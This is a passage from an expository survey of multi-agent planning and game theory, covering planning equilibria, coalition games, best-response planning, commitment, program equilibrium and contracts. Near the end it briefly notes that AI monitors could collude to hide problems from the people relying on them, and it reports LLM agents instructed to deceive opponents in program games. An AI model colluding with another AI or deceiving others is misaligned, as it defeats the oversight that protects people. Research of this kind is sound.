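A second example has several equilibria. Two robots, A and B, are in a hallway and want to enter a room through a narrow doorway. At each step a robot can go or wait, and if both go, neither gets through. In one equilibrium A goes first and B follows, and in another B goes first. Both plans are perfect for both robots. In an inferior equilibrium, each robot may either go or wait until one is through. This plan is only strong cyclic, because the robots could keep colliding or keep waiting for each other. Neither robot can do better by changing only its own plan, since a robot that always waits may wait forever,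 and one that always goes may collide forever.

Small changes to the doorway affect these results. If a collision leaves both robots unable to move, the inferior plan becomes weak and is no longer an equilibrium, because either robot would do better to let the other through first. If the door may close for good behind the first robot, the second has only a weak plan, which it cannot improve by acting alone. The robots then disagree about who should go first, and the definition of equilibrium does not determine which of them does. Bowling and colleagues conclude that agents need communication or another way to coordinate to choose between equilibria.

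Bowling and colleagues believed they had found a problem with no planning equilibrium, though they called it "rather contrived", and reported that equilibria provably exist for teams and for direct opponents. The grades also ignore probability, so if failure can be final, plans that succeed 99% of the time and 1% of the time are both weak. In rock-paper-scissors, the only planning equilibrium permits each player all three moves but doesn't specify how often to use them.

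Research on single agents in uncertain environments still uses the weak and strong grades. *FONDANT* (2026) looks for a best-effort policy when no strong one exists. If a strong policy exists, the best-effort policies are exactly the strong ones.

### Plans that run without observation

Bowling and colleagues' robots can see the current state and react to it. In *Extending Classical Planning to the Multi-agent Case*, Ben Larbi, Konieczny and Marquis (2007) consider agents that cannot observe anything during execution, or have no time to replan, such as fast-flying robots. Each agent chooses a fixed sequence of actions, and the sequences may interleave in any order.

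For example, an electrician robot has to change a light bulb and a painter robot has to paint the ceiling, which it cannot do in the dark. They share one ladder. Suppose the electrician plans to take the ladder, change the bulb and release the ladder, and the painter plans to take the ladder and paint. These five actions can interleave in ten ways. If an action that cannot succeed changes nothing, one order satisfies both robots and five satisfy only the electrician. In the other four, the painter takes the ladder first and neither robot succeeds, because the room is still dark and the electrician cannot reach the bulb.

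A *satisfaction profile* records which combinations of success and failure can occur. Ben Larbi and colleagues sort the profiles into five classes from one agent's point of view:

| Class | Meaning for the agent | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Always satisfied | it reaches its goal in every order | 4 |
| Mutual interest | the order matters to both agents, and some order satisfies both | 3 |
| Dependence | the order matters only to this agent | 2 |
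| Antagonism | the order matters to both agents, and no order satisfies both | 1 |
| Always dissatisfied | it never reaches its goal | 0 |

The two plans above have rank 3 for both robots. If the electrician left out the last step and kept the ladder, the painter could never succeed. The painter would then have no reason to let the electrician go first, so the electrician's rank would fall to 2. The ranking gives the electrician a reason to release the ladder when it no longer needs it.

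Ben Larbi and colleagues put these ranks into a payoff table and look for a Nash equilibrium. One exists if the agents have the same goals, but in general there may be several or none. The table can also be a prisoner's dilemma. In one example, both agents have rank 3 under one pair of plans. Each can raise its own rank to 4 by switching alone, but if both switch, both get rank 1.

Mutual interest ranks high because the agents can agree on an order that satisfies both. It has rank 3 whether most orders would work or only one, so the ranking is reasonable only if the agents coordinate and follow the agreed order. An agent with a *robust* plan, which succeeds whatever the other agent does, does not need an agreement.

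### What makes joint planning expensive

Both models compare complete plans, and the number of these grows exponentially. Brafman and Domshlak (2008), in *From One to Many*, asked when a planner can avoid that growth. They studied cooperative agents, but later work on self-interested ones builds on their model, MA-STRIPS. It extends STRIPS, the standard language for classical planning, by recording which agent can perform each action. A problem consists of

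$$\Pi=\langle P,\{A_i\},I,G\rangle,$$

where $P$ is the set of possible facts, $A_i$ the actions of agent $i$, $I$ the initial state and $G$ the goal.

An action is *internal* if it involves only facts that no other agent's actions need or change, and *public* otherwise. For a fleet of delivery trucks, driving is internal. Loading a package is public if another truck could also pick it up or drop it off there. Most of an exploration rover's actions are also internal, such as moving, warming up equipment and calibrating instruments. Taking a measurement is public if another rover could have taken it.

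Brafman and Domshlak's planner searches only for each agent's public actions and their order. It then checks whether each agent can fill in the internal actions between them. It starts by allowing each agent one public action and raises the limit until it finds a solution.

The cost depends on two measures of how tightly the agents are coupled. One is $\delta$, the smallest limit on public actions per agent that allows a solution. The other is $\omega$, the *tree-width* of a graph that links agents whose actions can affect one another. Tree-width is 1 if the graph is a tree, and it rises as the links form more and more overlapping cycles. In the worst case, the planning time is roughly

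$$f(\mathcal I)\cdot\exp(\delta)+\exp(\delta\omega),$$

where $f(\mathcal I)$ is the cost of planning for a single agent that must include certain public actions. If $\delta$ and $\omega$ stay fixed, the time grows only polynomially with the number of agents and the length of their plans. A hundred trucks that each exchange a few packages with their neighbours may therefore be easier to plan for than ten trucks that constantly exchange packages with all the others.

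The wording of the agents' promises also affects how long planning takes. Suppose a truck announces only that it will load a package at step 6. The planner then has to consider together all the trucks that might bring or remove the package, which links them all in the graph. If the truck also announces which truck will bring the package and at which step it will arrive, the planner can check each truck separately. In some problems this reduces the tree-width from about the number of agents to 1.

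The result is useful only if each agent's own planning problem is fairly easy. It also assumes that agents carry out the public actions the planner assigns to them.

### Coalitions with personal goals

Brafman, Domshlak and colleagues (2009), in *Planning Games*, dropped that assumption. In a *coalition-planning game*, each agent $\varphi$ has its own goal and pays for its own actions. Its utility from a joint plan $\pi$ is

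$$u_\varphi(\pi)=r_\varphi(\pi)-c_\varphi(\pi),$$

where $r_\varphi$ is the reward for reaching its goal and $c_\varphi$ the cost of its actions. An agent may need others to supply some of the preconditions for its actions, and they will help only if they benefit too.

A joint plan is *stable* if no group of agents has an alternative plan of its own that gives every member a higher utility. This resembles strong equilibrium, which assumes that agents outside the group keep to their original strategies. In a planning problem they may be unable to, because their actions may need preconditions that the deviating agents no longer supply. Brafman and colleagues therefore assume that outsiders do nothing.

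This can change which plans count as solutions. Suppose robot A can deliver a parcel only if B opens a gate, and B can recharge only if A plugs in the charger. Each robot gains 10 from achieving its own goal and loses 2 by helping the other, so each gets 8 if both help. A would get 10 if it didn't help and B still opened the gate, so "both help" is not a Nash equilibrium. But it is stable in the planning game, because if A deviates, B does nothing and A gets 0.

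The definition therefore suits agents that have a binding agreement or can withdraw their help from a partner that lets them down. If B must open the gate before A plugs in the charger, and nothing binds A, A can take its parcel through and leave without plugging in the charger.

### Why a tree guarantees a stable plan

Brafman and colleagues prove that a stable plan always exists if the graph of interactions has no cycles, and they give an algorithm that finds one. Such a graph can be drawn as a tree with one agent at the top. Suppose A is at the top, B below it and C at the bottom. Each can also do nothing, for a utility of 0:

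| Robot | Plan | Help needed | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | take the short route | none | 8 |
| C | take a long route and clear an aisle for B | none | 5 |
| B | use the cleared aisle | from C | 9 |
| B | go through the gate | from A | 7 |
| B | go round the building | none | 6 |
| A | open the gate and go through it | none | 7 |
| A | go round the building | none | 5 |

The algorithm first works upwards. For each agent, it removes plans that need help the agents below will not give. It then finds the best utility the agent can get without help from above and removes every plan worth less. C can get 8 on its own, so the algorithm removes C's long route. B can then no longer use the aisle. Its best option without A is worth 6, so B keeps both the gate and the route round the building. A keeps only its best plan, opening the gate.

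The algorithm then works downwards and gives each agent one of its remaining plans that fits the choice made above it. A opens the gate, B goes through it and C takes the short route, which gives them utilities of 7, 7 and 8.

No group can improve on this. In any connected group of deviators, the agent nearest the top gets help only from agents below it. The upward pass has already secured that agent at least as much as it could get with their help, unless one of them would have to accept less than it can get without help from above, in which case it would not join the group. If each agent's own plans are short, the algorithm's running time grows only polynomially with the number of agents.

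A stable plan can still be wasteful. The algorithm could also send B round the building for a utility of 6, although the gate is open. B cannot form a group with A to change this, because A already has its best plan and would not gain.

If the graph has a cycle, there may be no agent nearest the top, and a stable plan may not exist. Suppose three robots, A, B and C, can each work alone or with one partner. A prefers B, B prefers C and C prefers A. Each robot gets 3 from working with its preferred partner, 2 from working with the other and 1 from working alone. If A and B work together, B and C would both gain by forming a pair instead. C and A would then both gain by leaving B out, after which A and B would both gain by leaving C out. Unlike the robots sharing a crate in the earlier example, these robots cannot transfer utility, so they cannot make each other better offers.

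### Coalitions that bid for a contract

Brafman and colleagues also consider coalitions that compete for a contract. In an *auction-planning game*, several groups of agents could achieve the same goal. The buyer pays the winning coalition, which divides the money among its members. In one version, the buyer pays the coalition's costs plus a fixed bonus, and any winning bid is then stable if the interaction graph has no cycles.

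In another version, the buyer pays what the job would cost the agents outside the winning coalition, up to a fixed limit. The coalition's bonus is this payment minus its own cost. In the paper's example, four coalitions of seven agents can do the job:

| Coalition | Its cost | Cheapest plan without its members | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 5 | 3 | 5, by agents 2 and 4 | 2 |
| 1, 4 and 5 | 4 | 7, by agents 6 and 7 | 3 |
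| 2 and 4 | 5 | 3, by agents 3 and 5 | −2 |
| 6 and 7 | 7 | 3, by agents 3 and 5 | −4 |

Agents 3 and 5 could do the job for the lowest cost, but the coalition of agents 1, 4 and 5 earns a larger bonus. Agent 2 cannot compete without agent 4, so the coalition's nearest remaining rival would charge 7 instead of 5. Agent 5 receives the whole bonus of 3, since it could otherwise join agent 3 and share a bonus of 2. Agents 1 and 4 only recover their costs, because they have no winning bid without agent 5.

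This result is stable but worse for the buyer, who pays 7 instead of 5 for a job that costs more to carry out. It also depends on the rivals' costs. If agents 2 and 4 needed 6.1 instead of 5, agents 3 and 5 would earn a bonus of 3.1 and win.

The algorithm finds the best coalition by searching for its closest competitor. Starting with agent 5, it finds the plan of agents 3 and 5 and identifies agents 2 and 4 as the closest competitors. It then requires the coalition to include agent 4, which connects agent 5 to those competitors in the interaction graph. The lowest-cost plan that meets this condition uses agents 1, 4 and 5. The algorithm repeats this kind of search for each link in the graph, and the number of planning problems it solves grows at most quadratically with the number of agents.

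A year later, *Transferable Utility Planning Games* (Brafman, Domshlak and colleagues, 2010) combined joint planning with the core. Its model uses the joint plans each coalition can carry out to derive how much that coalition can earn, so it does not need a table of these amounts. Several existing compact descriptions of coalition games translate into this model, and for some classes of game it offers efficient ways to check whether the core is empty or contains a given division. *Resource Task Games* (2025) takes a related approach, in which agents pool resources to complete tasks to different degrees. It can represent any game with transferable payoffs without changing the core.

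### A planner for binding agreements

Crosby and Rovatsos (2011), in *Heuristic Multiagent Planning with Self-Interested Agents*, built a planner for coalition-planning games. They assume that coalitions can make binding agreements at no cost, but change the definition of stability in two ways. First, when a group deviates, outsiders settle on a stable plan of their own that takes the group's new plan as given, instead of doing nothing. Second, a deviation counts if it benefits one member and harms none, which rules out sending B round the building when the gate is open.

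Crosby and Rovatsos limit their method to *safe* games, in which no agent can benefit from invalidating another agent's plan. One way to solve these games is to calculate each agent's cost of reaching its goal alone, then use an ordinary planner to find a joint plan that costs no agent more than that. They state a theorem, without proof, that such a plan is stable in a safe game. The three robots that prefer different partners seem to be a problem for this theorem, because none of them gains by invalidating another's plan, yet every joint plan leaves some pair that would do better together.

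Their own algorithm guides its search by estimating how soon each agent could reach its goal alone and how soon with others' help. They tested it on grids from 3×3 to 7×7 squares, where agents collect and deliver parcels. On the largest problems it took 2.93 seconds on average, compared with 311 seconds for Metric-FF, a standard single-agent planner. All 500 of the algorithm's solutions were stable. Metric-FF's usual search method failed on every problem that required cooperation, so the comparison shows that ordinary planners can be badly suited to such problems. It is less informative about games that are not safe, because an agent in this game never gains by taking another's parcel.

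### Improving a plan one agent at a time

Jonsson and Rovatsos (2011), in *Scaling Up Multiagent Planning*, assume that nothing enforces agreements and look for a Nash equilibrium instead. Their *best-response planning* starts with any joint plan that works. Agents then take turns, each replacing its own part with the lowest-cost alternative, given what the others are doing. Each step is a single-agent planning problem, so existing planners can solve it. The process stops when no agent can lower its cost.

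The agents may never stop changing their plans. In the earlier example of two corridors, robot A would keep switching to whichever corridor is free, and the hostile robot B would keep following. *Synergistic Traffic Assignment* (2025) calls such a repeating sequence a *best-response cycle*.

Jonsson and Rovatsos prove that cycles cannot occur in *congestion planning problems*. In these, agents cannot help or block each other, and they affect one another only by using the same resources at the same time. The proof relies on a single number that falls whenever an agent lowers its own cost. If $n_r$ agents use resource $r$ and each pays $c_r(n_r)$, this number is

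$$\Phi=\sum_r\sum_{j=1}^{n_r}c_r(j),$$

added up over all time steps, together with any costs that depend only on an agent's own actions. Suppose two robots share a corridor that costs each of them 2, while a robot alone would pay 1. Then $\Phi=1+2=3$. If one moves to an empty corridor that costs 1, its own cost falls by 1 and $\Phi$ also falls by 1, to 2. Since every improvement lowers $\Phi$, the agents can never return to an earlier plan.

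The experiments used packets crossing randomly generated computer networks, where costs rose exponentially once a link exceeded its capacity. The figures are averages:

| Nodes | Agents | Total cost at start | Total cost at end | Rounds | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 35 | 33 | 2.4 | 33 |
| 100 | 100 | 595 | 435 | 4.4 | 669 |
| 100 | 200 | 1,997 | 1,124 | 6.4 | 3,484 |
| 10 | 100 | 2,828,941 | 9,344 | 7.4 | 64 |

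The savings were largest on crowded networks, because the starting plans ignored congestion. The final plans are equilibria, but they may not have the lowest total cost.

The starting plan can also determine who benefits. Suppose one corridor takes 1 minute to cross for a single robot but 3 minutes each for two, and another always takes 2 minutes. If one robot starts in each corridor, the robot in the first keeps its advantage, because the other would take longer if it joined. Jonsson and Rovatsos left to future work the question of how the result depends on the starting plan and the order in which agents revise their parts.

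They also tested the method on delivery, rover and satellite problems from a planning competition, where agents can help or block each other and the proof does not apply. It still stopped within three rounds whenever the underlying planner worked. For eight satellites, it shortened the joint plan from 10 steps to 4. It never reduced the total cost, because the starting plans already had the lowest possible cost. One of the two planners they used wrongly reported that the rover problems had no solution, and the other did the same for the delivery problems.

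In these problems, the method also requires more commitment than Jonsson and Rovatsos's description suggests. An agent can choose only plans that keep the others' plans executable. In one of their examples, agent 1 switches on a network link that agent 2 will use later. If agent 1 revises its plan, it must still switch on the link, though a self-interested agent might prefer not to. Congestion problems don't raise this issue because agents in them don't depend on each other's help.

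*Applying Strategic Multiagent Planning to Real-World Travel Sharing Problems* (2013) applied best-response planning to people who might share journeys. If vehicles have unlimited room, this is a congestion problem and the guarantee applies.

### Choosing a plan and then a schedule

Jordán and Onaindia use two games, an outer and an inner one, to handle agents whose plans interfere with each other. In the outer game, each agent chooses from a short list of its own plans. For every combination of choices, the inner game determines when the agents carry out their actions. At each step an agent can take its next action or wait, and waiting reduces its payoff.

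The program solves the inner game by *backward induction*, which starts with the last decisions and works back to the first, always choosing what is best for the agent whose turn it is. This excludes empty threats. The resulting payoffs fill the table for the outer game, where the program looks for a Nash equilibrium.

In one travel problem, agent A has a plan worth 17 and B has one worth 18, but the two plans conflict. In equilibrium, both agents keep these plans and wait two steps, which reduces their values to 15 and 16. In a second problem, their best plans cannot run together under any schedule. This problem has two pure equilibria, worth (15, 14) and (14, 15), and in each, one agent uses a longer plan to avoid the conflict.

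Jordán and Onaindia raised the penalty for each step of delay from 1 to 3.5 and reported a single equilibrium worth (9, 9), although another joint plan would give (16, 9). By their own table, the better plan is also an equilibrium, because B gets 9 either way. The example still shows how agents can get stuck with a poor result when one has no reason to make a change that would help the other.

The agents need no binding agreement, but the inner game assumes that they know each other's plans and do not switch plans during execution. If either agent could wait to avoid a conflict, the one that moves first makes the other wait, so the program chooses the order of moves at random. *A Better-Response Strategy for Self-Interested Planning Agents* (Jordán, Torreño and colleagues, 2018) later introduced a method that builds the joint plan while resolving conflicts and congestion, so it does not need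 a fixed list of plans.

### Recent work on paths

Research in 2025 and 2026 has produced stronger results for agents that move through a shared space. *Effective Game-Theoretic Motion Planning via Nested Search* (2025) chooses between equilibria by searching for the one with the lowest total cost for all the robots.

*Intermittent Strategic Cooperation of Two Selfish Agents on Graphs* (Shedlezki and Agmon, 2026) studies two agents that travel to different destinations and can save time by cooperating at certain places, such as a gate that two can open faster than one. Each agent chooses a complete path in advance, including any stops to wait for the other. Waiting can get an agent to its destination sooner, even if it causes a delay at first. In one example, an agent that could leave a gate at time 7 waits for its partner and leaves at time 8, but reaches its destination at time 18 instead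 of 19 because the partner can help again further on.

With $m$ places to cooperate, there may be up to $2^m$ patterns of cooperation. Shedlezki and Agmon prove that in any equilibrium where the agents cooperate, they travel separately to a meeting point, cooperate along one continuous stretch and then separate for good. An agent that knows its partner's path does best to join it as early as possible, which rules out many other patterns. At least one pure equilibrium always exists, though it may involve no cooperation. A polynomial-time algorithm finds every pure equilibrium for which no other is better for both agents.

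These agents need no enforcement, but if there are several equilibria, they still have to choose one. Shedlezki and Agmon compare bargaining rules for making that choice. Their proof covers only two agents, so it leaves out the rivalries between possible partners that can make larger groups unstable.

*Single-Agent Planning in a Multi-Agent System* (2025) plans for one agent instead of looking for a joint plan. The agent can see where the others are but does not know their goals or strategies, as in an interactive POMDP, where an agent plans using its models of the others. The experiments included grids of up to 32×32 squares with 50 agents.

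## From 2004: leaders, programs and contracts as means of commitment

Crosby and Rovatsos's planner assumes that coalitions can make binding agreements at no cost, while Jonsson and Rovatsos's planner does not use such agreements. Neither paper explains how an agent could bind itself. In the early 2000s, computer scientists began to study this as a separate problem, asking which commitments an agent should make and how others could rely on them.

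### Gaining by giving up options

The oldest model is Stackelberg's market leader, from 1934. Suppose two firms sell the same product, which costs nothing to make, at a price of 12 minus their combined output. If they choose their outputs at the same time, each makes 4 units and earns 16. If one firm fixes its output first, its best choice is 6 units. The other firm's best reply is 3, so the leader earns 18 and the other firm earns 9. But once the second firm has settled on 3, the leader could earn 20.25 by cutting its output to 4.5. If the second firm expects this, it will not settle on 3, so the leader gains from choosing first only if it cannot revise its choice.

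In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling argued more generally that a bargainer can gain by giving up options. Suppose two robots are playing chicken in the narrow corridor, and robot A disables its reverse gear while B is watching. B's best move is then to yield, and A gets 7. If B isn't watching, or has just disabled its own reverse gear, both get 0. Schelling distinguished such moves from threats and promises, which depend on what the other side does. Threats and promises need some means of commitment because a player may not want to carry them out when the time comes.

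### Announcing probabilities

A leader can also commit to a mixed strategy. Suppose robot A works in the near aisle of a warehouse. It gains 2 if robot B spends the day in the far aisle, out of its way, and 1 if A itself recharges at the far charger, which is faster. B gains 1 if it works in the aisle whose charger A is not using:

| | B works near | B works far |
|---|---|---|
| **A uses far charger** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
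| **A uses near charger** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Whatever B does, A gains 1 by using the far charger. In the only Nash equilibrium, A uses it, B works near and each gets 1. If A instead commits to the near charger, B moves to the far aisle and A gets 2. A can do better still by committing to toss a fair coin between the chargers. B is then indifferent between the aisles, and if it chooses the far one, A averages 2.5. (A can break the tie by using the near charger 51% of the time, which costs it only 0.01.)

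B must be able to check the probabilities, for example by watching A for many days or inspecting its control program. A must also keep following the coin toss, even though it would rather use the far charger every time.

In 2006, Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm showed how to find the best strategy to announce. For each action $b$ of the follower, the leader solves one linear program:

$$\max_{\sigma}\sum_a\sigma(a)\,u_A(a,b)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_a\sigma(a)\,u_B(a,b)\ge\sum_a\sigma(a)\,u_B(a,b')\ \text{ for every } b',$$

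where the probabilities $\sigma(a)$ are non-negative and add up to 1. The constraints make $b$ a best reply, and the leader announces the solution with the highest value. In the example, the program for "B works near" gives A 1 and the program for "B works far" gives it 2.5.

Computing the leader's optimal strategy in a two-player game takes polynomial time, whereas finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete. A Nash equilibrium requires both players' strategies to be best replies to each other, but with commitment only the follower's must be, and the leader can test the follower's actions one at a time.

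The problem becomes NP-hard if the follower may be one of several types with different payoffs and the leader does not know which. Each type may reply differently, so ten types with two actions each allow 1,024 combinations of replies, and the simple method solves a linear program for each combination. The problem is also NP-hard with three players. But if the leader can send each follower a private signal, like the traffic controller in the game of chicken, one linear program is enough for any number of followers.

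### Patrol schedules at an airport and in ports

Police at Los Angeles International Airport began using this model in 2007. A program called ARMOR chose when and where to set up checkpoints on the roads into the airport and which terminals to patrol with dogs. In 2011, the US Coast Guard began using a similar program, PROTECT, for boat patrols in the port of Boston. The defender is the leader in these problems because attackers can watch the patrols before choosing a target.

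ARMOR allows for several types of attacker, which makes its problem NP-hard, but its integer program avoids listing every combination of replies. PROTECT assumes that attackers are more likely to choose a target that is better for them, but may choose a worse one by mistake.

ARMOR's developers compared its schedules in simulations with schedules that gave every option equal probability. ARMOR did better, but the simulations used the same kind of payoff estimates as the program itself, so they could not test whether those estimates were right. The Coast Guard evaluation of PROTECT included real patrols. Before PROTECT, the patrols followed a weekly pattern that an observer could have learned. Afterwards they were harder to predict, and a team of experts playing the part of attackers judged them a stronger deterrent.

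These evaluations support the claim that the programs make patrols less predictable, but they can't show that the programs prevented attacks. Attacks on any one airport or port are so rare that a few years without one would be likely under either schedule. Attackers who gave up leave no record, and others may have chosen a less protected target elsewhere. Any sensible randomisation might have produced part of the benefit, even without calculating the best probabilities. Checkpoints can also lead to arrests for ordinary crimes, but those arrests provide little evidence about the attackers in the model.

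### Programs that read each other

A leader's announcement does not help in the crate problem where a robot gets 5 for leaving its partner, because if A commits to carrying, B leaves. *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2024) lets the leader also promise payments. A could promise to carry and to pay B 1 for doing the same. B would then have no reason to leave, but A would keep only 3, which it can earn by working alone.

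A needs to commit to carrying only if B does. But if both robots make this promise, each one's action depends on the other's, and the promises do not determine what happens. The robots can avoid this circle by making their promises depend on each other's programs rather than actions. Suppose each robot submits a program that acts for it and can read the other's program. Both submit this one: "If the other program is identical to this one, carry. Otherwise, work alone." Both robots then carry and get 4. If B submits anything else, A's program works alone, and B can get at most 3.

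Several authors described this matching program independently of any wider theory. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) traces it to papers by McAfee in 1984 and Howard in 1988. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz gave the general definition of a *program equilibrium*, a Nash equilibrium in which players choose programs instead of actions. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011), in *Program equilibrium*, call the concept one of the most ingenious applications of computer science to game theory. The matching program must know its own text to compare itself with another program. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) points out that this is possible because a programmer can write a program that reproduces its own text.

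The same device can support many other outcomes. Each program plays its part of an agreed plan if the other program is the expected one, and otherwise plays whatever hurts the other player most. Neither player gains by deviating if the plan gives each at least what it could get under this punishment. Tennenholtz proved that every feasible pair of payoffs that meets this condition can be achieved in a program equilibrium. In the crate problem, each robot must get at least 3. In one equilibrium, B always carries and A leaves B at the crate a quarter of the time, which gives A 4.25 and B exactly 3.

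In 2010, Adam Kalai, Ehud Kalai, Ehud Lehrer and Dov Samet proved a similar result, the *commitment folk theorem*. It covers conditional commitments of any kind, including contracts and laws, and each player can choose to play the original game without committing. For any two-player game, they construct a set of commitment devices that lets the players reach every feasible outcome that gives each at least its guaranteed payoff.

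Businesses already use such devices. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* gives the example of shops that promise to match any competitor's lower price. Cutting prices then attracts no customers, so every shop can charge what a monopolist would. This is efficient for the shops, but their customers, who are not players in the game, pay more.

### Proof and simulation instead of matching

The matching program is fragile. If B's programmer adds a space or renames a variable, the two programs no longer match, and A's program works alone. Comparing what the programs do instead of how they are written would avoid this, but no general method can decide whether two programs behave identically.

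A program can decide whether to cooperate by looking for a proof that the other program will cooperate, as in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014). A version called DupocBot ("Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation") cooperates if it finds a proof of at most $k$ characters that its opponent will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. If its proof system proves only true statements, no opponent can exploit it.

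DupocBot can cooperate with its own copy, even though each cooperates only if it can first prove that the other will. Let $c$ be the statement that DupocBot cooperates with its copy. From the program's text, the proof system can establish that if $c$ has a short enough proof, then $c$ is true. According to Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if $c$ is provable, then $c$ is true" can also prove $c$ itself. A proof of $c$ therefore exists, and Andrew Critch and colleagues showed that both copies find it and cooperate if $k$ is large enough.

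*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) puts these arguments into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. It also settles an open question about how DupocBot fares against CupodBot, which cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect.

The other reply is to run the opponent's program and see what it does. Two programs that only simulate each other would never stop. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes a program that avoids this by cooperating immediately with a small probability $\varepsilon$ and otherwise simulating its opponent and copying the result. When two such programs meet, one of the simulations eventually cooperates without running another, and every program above it copies that choice. With $\varepsilon=0.05$, this takes 20 runs on average. In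 the crate problem, an opponent that always works alone gets $5\varepsilon+3(1-\varepsilon)=3.1$, less than the 4 it would get by carrying.

With three players, the number of simulations grows exponentially because each program must simulate two others. Each simulation starts $2-2\varepsilon$ more on average, or 1.9 in this example, and after ten levels there are more than 600. A shared source of randomness solves this by making all simulations at the same level stop together, much as a shared coin lets teammates coordinate.

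Designers do not all have to choose the same approach. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* shows that a proof-based program and a simulation-based one can also cooperate with each other in equilibrium. But the designers still have to agree on an outcome. If A's program cooperates only when it can leave B at the crate a quarter of the time, and B's program cooperates only for equal shares, both robots may end up working alone. Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium, so access to each other's programs makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it.

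### If the programs are partly hidden

All these methods assume that each player can read the program that will actually run. A company may be unwilling to publish its program, and a rival may suspect that the published version is a decoy. A neural network's weights may also be too complicated for a reader to infer much about its behaviour.

Duclaux and colleagues therefore replace the opponent's program with a signal about it. They model the signal as a function $\tau_i$ that turns the opponent's program into a set of probabilities over the programs it might be. If the signal always identifies the program, this is the ordinary program game. If the signal is always the same, a program learns nothing about its opponent, so the players are back in the original game. In their experiments on the prisoner's dilemma, more transparency increased the cooperation that an equilibrium could sustain.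 It also increased cooperation under *replicator dynamics*, a model of a population in which programs with above-average payoffs become more common.

Duclaux and colleagues do not assume that more cooperation is always better. Some safety methods use one AI system to check another, and these fail if the two cooperate to hide problems from the people they work for. Such systems may find it easier to collude the more they know about each other. The people relying on the checks are outsiders to the agreement, like customers of the shops that match prices.

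### Language models as authors and readers

Until recently, researchers wrote almost all the programs in these games. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested whether language models could write them. They first gave models 239 existing strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 87.6% of the time. It was still right 84.2% of the time after the researchers replaced all the names in the code with meaningless ones, so it did not depend much on recognising famous strategies by name. The models made more mistakes on strategies that used randomness.

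The crate problem shows roughly how accurate a reader needs to be. Suppose A goes to the crate only if it predicts from B's program that B will carry, and its predictions are right with probability $x$. B then gets $4x$ on average by carrying and $5(1-x)+3x$ by working alone, so carrying is better if $x$ is above 5/6, or about 83%. The 2025 models only just reached this level. Newer models should do better, but a designer who wanted to deceive them would look for programs they misread.

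In the second experiment, agents based on the language model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other. Each match had ten stages. At each stage, the agents submitted new programs, which could read each other's code and then played ten rounds. Before writing a new program, an agent saw its opponent's previous one. Some agents were told only to maximise their score, some to do so without deception or exploitation, and some to use deception where it helped.

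One game was the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In the other, the Coin Game, a player gains 1 for collecting a coin of their own colour and loses 2 when the opponent takes a coin of that colour. All three types generally did best against cooperative agents. The other two types exploited the cooperative agents somewhat, but the deceptive agents did not substantially outscore their opponents. When Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner put the average scores into a replicator dynamics model, the pure score-maximisers took over in the Coin Game. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative agents and a population of deceptive agents were both stable.

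These results are only weak evidence that reading each other's programs helps agents cooperate. The agents' programs analysed the opponent's code most at the first stage and much less afterwards. In the prisoner's dilemma, they became simpler and settled on variants of tit for tat, which copies the opponent's last move and works without reading its code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that the agents switched from reading code during play to adjusting their programs between stages. Only 9.9% of the later programs showed no reaction to the opponent's previous program.

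*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) also uses language models as approximate interpreters of other agents' code. This makes program equilibrium more practical, since a model can interpret code that it could not formally analyse. But the approach lacks DupocBot's guarantee, because a plausible interpretation may be wrong.

### Contracts that transfer rewards

Agents that cannot read each other's programs may still be able to make payments depend on what they do. Haupt, Christoffersen and colleagues (2024), in *Formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, add such contracts to a Markov game. Before play, an agent proposes a contract and the others accept or reject it. If all accept, each agent's reward in state $s$ after joint action $a$ becomes

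$$r_i'(s,a)=r_i(s,a)+\theta_i(s,a),\qquad\sum_i\theta_i(s,a)=0.$$

The transfers $\theta_i$ add up to zero because whatever one agent pays, another receives. For example, agents that share a polluted river could agree to pay whoever cleans it an amount that depends on how much waste is left. If any agent refuses the contract, they all play the original game.

Suppose the two robots agree that a robot that leaves its partner at the crate must pay the partner 3.5. The leaver now gets 1.5 instead of 5, and the robot left behind gets 3.5 instead of 0. Carrying is then better for each robot whatever the other does, because it earns 4 instead of 1.5 if the partner carries and 3.5 instead of 3 if the partner leaves. The earlier fine of 2 made cooperation possible but left "both alone" as a second equilibrium. The contract removes that equilibrium because the penalty compensates the robot left behind.

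Haupt and colleagues prove that under certain conditions, every *subgame-perfect equilibrium* of the game with contracts achieves the highest possible total reward. In such an equilibrium, the agents must choose well after every possible history, which rules out empty threats. This result holds because a proposer can keep any reward beyond what the others need to accept. In the crate problem, A could add a clause that B pays it 0.9 when both carry. B would accept, since it would get 3.1 instead of 3, and A would get 4.9. A therefore has an incentive to propose a contract that maximises the total, although B gets little of the gain.

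The theorem requires that every agent observe the full state, that contracts be binding, and that the available contracts be varied enough to reward or punish whatever matters. In a weaker result that also covers partial observation, Haupt and colleagues show that a richer set of contracts leads to higher total reward.

Learning agents still have to discover which contracts are worth signing. An agent that tries a contract before it knows how to act under it may do badly and learn to reject it. Haupt and colleagues reduce this problem with a method based on multi-objective learning, in which agents practise under many contracts, treating each as a separate objective.

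They tested contracts in simple one-move games and in simulations of traffic, pollution and a shared resource. An earlier version, *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* (2022), used groups of two, four and eight agents and reported that standard learning algorithms found socially optimal policies once contracts were available. The simulation enforced the contracts automatically, so these experiments measure how well agents can use enforceable contracts, not whether they would find ways to evade enforcement.

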